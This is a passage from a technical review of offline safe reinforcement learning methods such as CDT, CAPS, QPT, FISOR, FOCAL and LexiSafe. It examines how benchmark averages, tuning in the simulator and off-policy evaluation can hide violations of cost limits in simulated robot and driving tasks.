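Despite these problems, the two tables agree on the main points. Of the four methods, BC-Safe met the limit on the most tasks in both tables, CPQ earned no reward from driving, and BCQ-Lag often violated the limit in Safety-Gymnasium. BCQ-Lag's worst result in the second table was on HalfCheetah's speed task, where it incurred 57 times the permitted cost, or about 571 in an episode. The highest cost of any run in that dataset was about 250, so BCQ-Lag's policy was behaving well outside its training data.

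A third comparison gives similar results. OmniSafe tested BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE on two circle tasks with three mixtures of safe and unsafe data, at a cost limit of 25. Across the six cases, BCQ-Lag's cost was 3.1 to 5 times the limit, and COptiDICE's was 2 to 3.6 times.

### What the averages hide

DSRL averages normalised cost over three limits, so a policy can pass overall while breaking the strictest one. For example, a policy that ignores the limit and always has a cost of 30 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at limits of 20, 40 and 80, for an average of 0.875. Any constant cost up to about 34 passes in Safety-Gymnasium, and up to about 17 in the other two simulators. Cloning all runs produces a policy that ignores the limit in this way. On one goal-reaching task its normalised cost was 0.95, or a cost of about 33, well over the lowest limit of 20.

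The average also hides whether a method responds to the limit. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several methods separately at three limits and found that some had higher costs when the limit was stricter. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over three limits, as DSRL does. It also takes some comparison figures from DSRL's code and others from the methods' original code, which is another source of differences.

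Averaging over episodes hides rare but serious violations. BC-Safe's cost on the four-legged robot's circle task averaged 0.96, just within the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.67. Since costs can't be negative, at least one episode must have had more than five times the permitted cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) acknowledges this problem. Its method evaluates the safety of individual states during training, but its published results, like DSRL's, show only whether the average episode cost met the limit.

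Three training runs is also a small sample. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) retested some of the methods on 15 DSRL tasks, with five seeds each, and calculated 95% confidence intervals. BC-Safe met the limit on 12 of the 15. On the swimming robot's speed task, its average cost was 37 ± 31 against a limit of 20, so even five runs were not enough to tell whether it was safe. On Hopper's speed task, its average cost of 18 was within the limit, but the interval extended to 32. Someone who trains a single policy could get one with a much higher cost than the average.

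### Tuning with trials that a designer would not have

Liu and colleagues tuned the methods in three stages. With no cost limit, they first found settings that let each method complete its task. They then set a limit of 40 and searched for the best safety settings, such as the strength of the cost penalty. Finally, they adjusted settings specific to each method. At every stage they evaluated policies in the simulator to measure the best each method could do.

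BCQ-Lag failed 30 times even with this help, and it would probably do no better with settings chosen from records alone.

A method can also use the simulator during training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) found that the published training procedure for LSPC, a competing method, relied on simulator access. For a fairer comparison, the researchers retrained LSPC for the same number of steps as the other methods and reported its final policy.

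Tuning less is a partial remedy. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) warns that choosing settings separately for each dataset gives overly optimistic results, so it uses one configuration for each family of tasks and takes its main settings from earlier methods rather than from its own test scores. This is stricter than usual, but the researchers who first chose those settings may have done so through trials in the same simulators.

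### Could off-policy evaluation replace the trials?

Off-policy evaluation uses existing records to estimate the reward or cost of a new policy. Fitted Q-evaluation does this with another critic, while COptiDICE reweights the records. If such estimates were reliable, a designer could train many policies, discard those with a high estimated cost and choose the one with the highest estimated reward from the rest, without running any of them.

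But the evaluation method has its own settings, and van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why ordinary held-out data cannot show which settings are best. Held-out records in supervised learning contain the right answer, but no record here contains the new policy's long-run cost, which is what the method estimates. Checking instead whether each estimate agrees with the recorded cost of the next step plus the estimate that follows can favour the wrong critic when outcomes depend on chance.

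Suppose a decision leads half the time to a harmless situation and half the time to one that incurs a cost of 10. Without discounting, the correct cost estimates are 5 for the decision, 0 for the harmless situation and 10 for the other. A wrong critic estimates 5, 2.5 and 7.5, respectively.

| Critic | Squared error, first step | Squared error, second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (5, then 0 or 10) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
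| Wrong (5, then 2.5 or 7.5) | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

The wrong critic scores better, even though it underestimates the cost of the dangerous situation by a quarter. The correct critic has a large error at the first step only because the situation that follows cannot be predicted at that point.

Van der Laan and colleagues avoid this by comparing critics in pairs. For each held-out step, they multiply a critic's one-step error by the difference between its estimate and the other critic's:

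$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_t\big(Q_i-Q_j\big)(s_t,a_t)\,\big[Q_i(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma Q_i(s_t',\pi)\big]\Big|.$$

Here $Q_i(s',\pi)$ is the average estimate over the new policy's actions. The method averages the errors before taking the absolute value, so chance errors tend to cancel. It then subtracts a penalty for large differences between the two critics and chooses the critic whose worst score against any rival is lowest. In the example, with cost in place of reward, only the correct critic scores 0 before the penalty. The penalty is the same for both critics, so the method chooses the correct one.

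Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method on Hopper and on DeepOPE, a set of evaluation problems. It was competitive with LSTD-Tournament, an earlier method that compares critics in pairs, and often more accurate on Hopper. Their guarantee is relative to the best critic available, so if every candidate badly underestimates cost, the method will still choose one of them. The version with the weakest conditions also needs records of the states and actions that the new policy would visit, and none exist for a policy that chooses the untried action C. Off-policy evaluation is therefore more useful for policies that stay near the data than for detecting the dangerous departures that BCQ and CQL were designed to prevent.

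Some researchers use simpler substitutes. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trained policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops, using records of buses that nobody had held back. It chose between settings without a trial by comparing the average value that each policy's own critic predicted at the end of training. In later tests of 100 simulated episodes per policy, some of the policies kept the buses more evenly spaced than one trained online. The same shortcut would be risky for cost, because choosing the policy with the lowest predicted cost favours policies whose critics underestimate cost the most.

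*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) builds a simple simulator that uses the most similar recorded cases to predict what will happen. It uses this simulator to choose settings for a program that will then learn online. Such a simulator can reproduce recorded harms but has no basis for predicting unrecorded ones.

Chemingui and colleagues consider off-policy evaluation too unstable to repeat in every round of training, so their practical algorithm chooses among a few fixed cost multipliers and learns which work best. Using two multipliers was already effective on DSRL, and using more than five added little. However, their relaxed assumptions still require value estimates that are right on average, which biased critics do not provide.

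Haroon and Fleming check the training data instead of the policy. They rank the recorded runs by apparent safety, keep the top ones and train a policy to imitate them. To test how many unsafe runs remain in the selection, they look up whether each of 200 runs, chosen at random from all those recorded, exceeded its limit. With their settings, the test has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs are unsafe. The strictest selection keeps 15% of the runs, so it contains about 30 of the 200 checked runs. To be certified, it can have no more than about four unsafe runs among these.

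The procedure certified a selection on only four of the 15 tasks. On the other 11, it returned a cautious selection without a guarantee. The cloned policies met the limit on 12 tasks, the same number as BC-Safe's policies, but used far fewer safety labels. The guarantee covers only the training data, and Haroon and Fleming state that they measure the policy's cost rather than bound it.

### Evidence from outside the simulator

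All the violations reported above were measured in simulations, and Liu and colleagues name real-world data as a goal for future work. The sepsis and warehouse studies used real records, but they estimated reward, not how often a BCQ or CQL policy would exceed a cost limit in practice.

A field trial would need many more runs than these benchmarks use. A policy that completes 20 test runs without exceeding the cost limit could still have a true violation rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it exceeds the limit in fewer than one run in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.

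## How do later methods handle limits that change or must never be broken?

BCQ-Lag and similar methods train a policy for one cost limit, so a new limit requires retraining. They also control only average cost, which allows serious violations in single runs. Several later methods avoid retraining by applying the limit when the policy runs instead of during training. Some methods address the violations by estimating which states still leave a way to avoid one. Average costs are much lower with these methods, and reward is often lower too, but none of them guarantees that a trained policy will never break a rule.

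### A sequence model with a cost target

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a crop-spraying drone whose power limit changes with its battery charge. A method that uses a Lagrange multiplier has to keep the limit fixed during training, because changing it can make the multiplier unstable.

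The constrained decision transformer (CDT) has no multiplier. As *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes, it is a sequence model that predicts the next action from the last few steps. Its input at each step includes the state and two totals, the reward still to come and the cost still to come:

$$R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}r_{t'},\qquad C_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}c_{t'}.$$

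Both totals are known for a recorded run. CDT learns to imitate the recorded actions given these totals, with a small bonus for varied choices. When the policy runs, the designer supplies the starting totals, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. If the first step earns a reward of 2 at a cost of 1, the totals become 78 and 9.

A designer may set a reward target higher than any recorded run earned within the cost target. The model might then reach the reward target by exceeding the cost target. To prevent this, CDT picks an unachievable pair of targets, finds the recorded run with the highest reward within the cost target, and adds a copy of that run to the training data, labelled with those targets.

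In the earlier junction example, run 1 earns 8 at a cost of 5 and run 2 earns 4 at a cost of 1. For a target reward of 8 at a cost of 2, CDT would add a copy of run 2. A model that follows this copy stays within the limit but earns only 4, whereas joining the two runs at the junction would earn 9 at a cost of 2.

The CDT paper tested the method on five tasks with simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots, at a cost limit of 10.

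| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.83 | 0.72 | 5 |
| CDT without relabelled runs | 0.85 | 1.54 | 0 |
| BC-Safe | 0.71 | 0.39 | 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.79 | 2.67 | 0 |

CDT therefore needed relabelling to meet the limit, and relabelling reduced its reward only slightly. Choosing actions randomly also mattered, since a version that always predicted a single action had an average cost 4.6 times the limit, mostly because of one task. When the researchers changed the cost target without retraining, CDT's actual cost changed with it, but levelled off once the target exceeded the highest cost in the data.

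Like BCQ, CDT relies on recorded actions, but it has no critic, so it can treat a risky action as safe when the recorded runs were lucky. Cloning only the safe runs can lead to the same error. If an action incurs a cost of 50 one time in ten and no cost otherwise, most of its recorded uses match a cost target of 0. CDT filters out lucky runs when they are rare, but here they are the majority. On the DSRL benchmark, Hu and colleagues found that CDT exceeded a cost limit of 10 on 14 of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

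### Switching between trained policies

Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS), by Chemingui and colleagues, trains a reward critic $Q_r$ and a cost critic $Q_c$ with an ordinary offline method, such as IQL, instead of using target totals. From these critics it derives one policy that maximises reward, one that minimises cost and, optionally, several that maximise $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ for different fixed values of $\lambda$.

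At each step, every policy proposes an action. CAPS keeps the actions that satisfy

$$c_{<t}+Q_c(s_t,a)\le d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far in this run. It then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, or the action with the lowest estimated cost if none remains. The cost critic assumes that the cost-minimising policy takes over after the action, so an action passes if switching to full caution afterwards would still keep the expected total within the limit.

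In the three-action example, only A passes at a limit of 3. If the designer raises the limit to 5, B also passes and CAPS chooses it without retraining. At a limit of 3, CAPS gets a reward of 5, while the best mixture of A and B gets 7.

In tests by Chemingui and colleagues, the IQL version of CAPS met the cost limit on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks. Using two policies, one for reward and one for cost, worked nearly as well as using a larger set. However, when Hu and colleagues tested CAPS at a single limit of 10, it stayed within the limit on only 25 tasks.

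CAPS resembles BCQ in choosing among a few proposed actions, and its IQL version trains its critics only on recorded actions. CAPS does not deliberately raise its cost estimates. Its safety guarantee assumes, for simplicity, that the cost critic is exact, although Chemingui and colleagues note that they could extend the guarantee to bounded errors.

Even an exact critic is not enough to enforce a limit when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the limit is 5, and the reward-maximising policy keeps proposing the action with a one-in-ten chance of costing 50. Its expected cost is 5, so it passes. If it incurs no cost, the total so far is still 0, and the action passes again. Over ten steps, the expected total is about 33, more than six times the limit. The shield described earlier has the same weakness.

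### Adding critics to the sequence model

Hu and colleagues combine the two approaches in the Q-learning penalised transformer (QPT). It starts from CDT's sequence model and relabelled runs, then adds one term to the training objective that favours actions with a high estimated reward and another that penalises actions with a high estimated cost. The original imitation term keeps the policy near the data, much as the cloning term does in TD3+BC.

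QPT also uses the critics when the policy runs. It pairs 50 slightly different reward targets with the same cost target and generates one action for each pair. It discards actions whose estimated cost exceeds the cost still allowed, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. As in BCQ, the candidates come from a model of recorded behaviour. The filter and the fixed cost penalty replace the multiplier.

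Hu and colleagues tested the parts on a driving task with hard roads and dense traffic, and on the Hopper speed task. Each cell shows reward, then normalised cost.

| Version | Driving | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model alone | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 1.49 |
| With relabelled runs | 0.40 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
| Relabelled runs and reward term | 0.48 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.99 |
| Relabelled runs and cost term | 0.43 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
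| Relabelled runs and both terms | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.51 |
| Relabelled runs and filter | 0.46 / 0.91 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Everything except relabelled runs | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
| Full QPT | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.45 |

On Hopper, relabelling alone brought the cost within the limit, and full QPT raised the reward considerably. The driving results are less clear-cut. With the cost term but not the reward term, the policy used only 14% of the permitted cost and earned a reward of 0.43. With full QPT, the reward was 0.07 higher, but the policy used 81% of the permitted cost. The driving reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 for anything from 1 to 100 candidates.

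QPT trains two cost critics and uses the smaller estimate in its targets, a practice that Xu and colleagues avoided when estimating cost. This choice is less cautious because the filter may then pass actions that it should reject. The ablations do not compare it with using the larger estimate.

QPT's theorem limits how far its expected reward can fall short of the best policy's. The bound is

$$\epsilon\Big(\frac1\alpha+3\Big)H^2-H\sigma,$$

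with a matching bound for cost. Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, and $\alpha$ is the smallest probability that recorded behaviour achieves the target. The theorem assumes, without proving it, that the critics raise the probability of choosing the best action by at least $\sigma$.

The bound is useful only if the environment is almost deterministic. With 1,000 steps, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\sigma=0$, it is below the highest possible total of 1,000 only if fewer than one step in 13,000 has an unusual outcome. The cost half of the proof also has a sign error, since it treats the product of an increase in probability and a cost that is never negative as negative.

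### Which states can still avoid a violation?

CDT, CAPS and QPT all track the cost in the current run, but their tests still measure average cost. If a rule must hold at every step, a method instead needs to check whether a violation is still avoidable.

A state is feasible if some policy can avoid violations from then on. Suppose a car is moving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, cannot steer around it, and can slow by at most 8 metres per second each second. It needs 25 metres to stop. Its state is feasible at 30 metres from the wall but infeasible at 20 metres, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

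With $h(s)$ positive when a state breaks the rule, the worst violation that remains unavoidable is

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The feasible states are those with $V_h^*(s)\le0$. FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, estimates this value from records. It sets $h$ to −1 in a safe state and 25 in a violation, and trains a hazard critic towards the target

$$(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h(s')\}.$$

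Computing $V_h$ requires finding the least dangerous action in each state. A search over all actions would tend to pick unrecorded ones whose hazard the critic underestimates. BCQ and CQL address the same problem for reward. FISOR avoids it by reversing IQL's asymmetric loss, so that $V_h$ moves towards the lowest hazard among the recorded actions.

The feasibility test is cautious because $V_h$ moves only part of the way from the average hazard toward the lowest. Suppose 20% of the recorded actions in a state are safe, with a hazard of −1, and the rest lead to a violation, with a hazard of 25. At FISOR's setting of 0.9, $V_h$ is about 7, so the state counts as infeasible even though the data contain a safe action. With these hazards, at least 74% of the actions would have to be safe for the state to count as feasible.

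With a discount factor of 0.99, the test also fails to classify a state as infeasible when an unavoidable violation is more than 324 steps away.

FISOR first learns hazard values, then learns reward values with IQL, and finally trains a diffusion model to imitate selected recorded actions. The resulting policy favours safe actions with high reward in feasible states, and low-hazard actions regardless of reward in infeasible states. This rule replaces the multiplier. The training stages do not interfere with one another because the critics are finished before policy training begins. Like BCQ, FISOR uses a generative action model, but it does not use CQL's penalty.

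In the tests by Hu and colleagues, FISOR met the limit on 33 of the 38 DSRL tasks. Its average reward was lower than BC-Safe's in Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.42 compared with 0.58) but higher in driving. All five failures were on navigation tasks, and on two of them the cost was about 12 times the limit. FISOR also needs recorded violations, as the PROCO experiments showed.

### A faster policy that uses the same idea

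A method from November 2026, feasibility-optimized conditional actor learning (FOCAL), keeps FISOR's hazard values but changes the policy. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* replaces the diffusion model with a VAE like BCQ's. For a recorded action $a$ and the VAE's version of it, $\hat a$, training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_rQ_r(s,\hat a)\quad\text{or}\quad\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_hQ_h(s,\hat a),$$

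plus the usual VAE term that keeps the codes close to a normal distribution. The first objective applies in feasible states and the second in infeasible ones. Since each record uses only one critic, nothing has to weigh reward against hazard. FOCAL skips records where the two hazard estimates disagree about safety. Unlike QPT, it takes the larger of two hazard estimates, and for reward it takes the smaller of two.

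FISOR instead gives each recorded action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage. At a temperature of 1, if the critic overestimates an advantage by 3, the weight is about 20 times too large. FOCAL's update is less sensitive to such errors. When the researchers tested FOCAL with exponential weights, capping the largest, costs varied more on two tasks and sometimes exceeded the limit during training.

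To choose an action, FOCAL draws 16 random codes and decodes them into candidate actions. It rejects those that its hazard critic marks as unsafe and, of the rest, takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it takes the least hazardous candidate. The codes also vary less as the state gets closer to being infeasible, which keeps the candidates nearer to typical recorded actions.

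This adjustment helped on a car navigation task, where the normalised cost was 0.80, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 for three fixed amounts of variation. It also did best on a drone task, with a cost of 0.58. It is less clear why it helped. On the drone task, always using the narrowest variation gave a cost of 1.33 and always using the widest gave 0.80, so narrowing the choice does not make a policy safer by itself.

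The paper compares FOCAL with earlier methods on 26 DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. Each cell shows average reward, then average normalised cost.

| Simulator | BCQ-Lag | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive | 0.59 / 7.48 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

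FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks. FOCAL earned more reward in the first two simulators, but on the driving tasks it earned about the same as FISOR at nearly three times the cost. FOCAL was also much faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking robot, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR. The comparison leaves out 12 tasks, including all five on which Hu and colleagues found that FISOR exceeded the limit.

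Violations can still occur when the limit here is met. On one driving task, a normalised cost of 0.94 corresponds to a cost of 4.7 per run. The researchers also checked the hazard critic on three tasks where violations happened. It had marked as safe between 12.5% and 25.7% of the actions chosen at steps that preceded or included a violation. The check was based on what eventually happened, so some of these errors may reflect bad choices later in the run.

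The same figures imply that about 970 of the 6,000 test steps on the car-circle task preceded or included a violation, so at least four of the 20 runs must have contained one. This is inconsistent with the average cost of 0.00 that the main results list for that task, so the two sets of figures probably come from different tests. The paper states that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states. FOCAL's bound on hazard applies to the actions used as training targets, not to those the policy takes.

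### Starting from behaviour that is already safe

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, avoid unsafe records by assuming a behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ that never leaves a safe set of states. The new policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where a larger $\lambda$ keeps it closer to $\pi_\beta$. An action that the behaviour policy never takes therefore has zero probability, whatever its estimated value.

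This replaces the cost critic and multiplier with a strong assumption. If the behaviour policy in the three-action example were safe and never took C, the new policy would never take C either. But a neural network trained to imitate safe records may give C a small probability. If that probability were 1%, with $\lambda=1$ and C's value still wrongly estimated at 12, the new policy would choose C about 69% of the time. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a policy to safe data does not strictly guarantee safety when the policy runs.

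### Safety before reward

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the objectives in a fixed order. Each training step first updates the policy to imitate recorded actions with low estimated cost, then updates the same network to favour actions with high estimated reward minus a penalty on cost. As in IQL, the critics use only recorded actions. The cost critic is biased towards higher estimates.

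LexiSafe still uses a Lagrange multiplier to set the cost penalty in its second update. As described, the program wrongly adjusts the multiplier using cost estimated from a random batch of records, which does not change when the policy does. In the three-action example, the recorded cost is 1.6, below the limit of 3. The multiplier would therefore stay at zero even if the new policy always chose B, and only the first update would hold cost down.

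The method still met the limit on all 12 tasks that Yang and colleagues tested, with an average reward of 0.69 and an average normalised cost of 0.56. FISOR also met every limit, with a lower average reward of 0.42 and a lower average cost of 0.06. The tests covered speed limits, running and circling, but none of Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, which other methods often failed.

The ordering is more useful when there are several kinds of harm. In a driving test, the researchers ranked crashes above speeding, then reversed the order. Both times, LexiSafe reduced the higher-ranked cost first, then the other, then raised reward while keeping both costs within their limits. A version of IQL that subtracted weighted costs from the reward did not produce a satisfactory policy at any of the crash weights tested.

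LexiSafe limits expected cost, so single runs can still exceed the limit. Its theory relies on broad data, as that of Le and colleagues does, so it does not cover policies that choose C. The data required grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 1.6 billion at the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, before other terms are included. The theorems bound the cost of the policy that results from minimising cost, but for the final policy, after reward training, they bound only the loss of reward.
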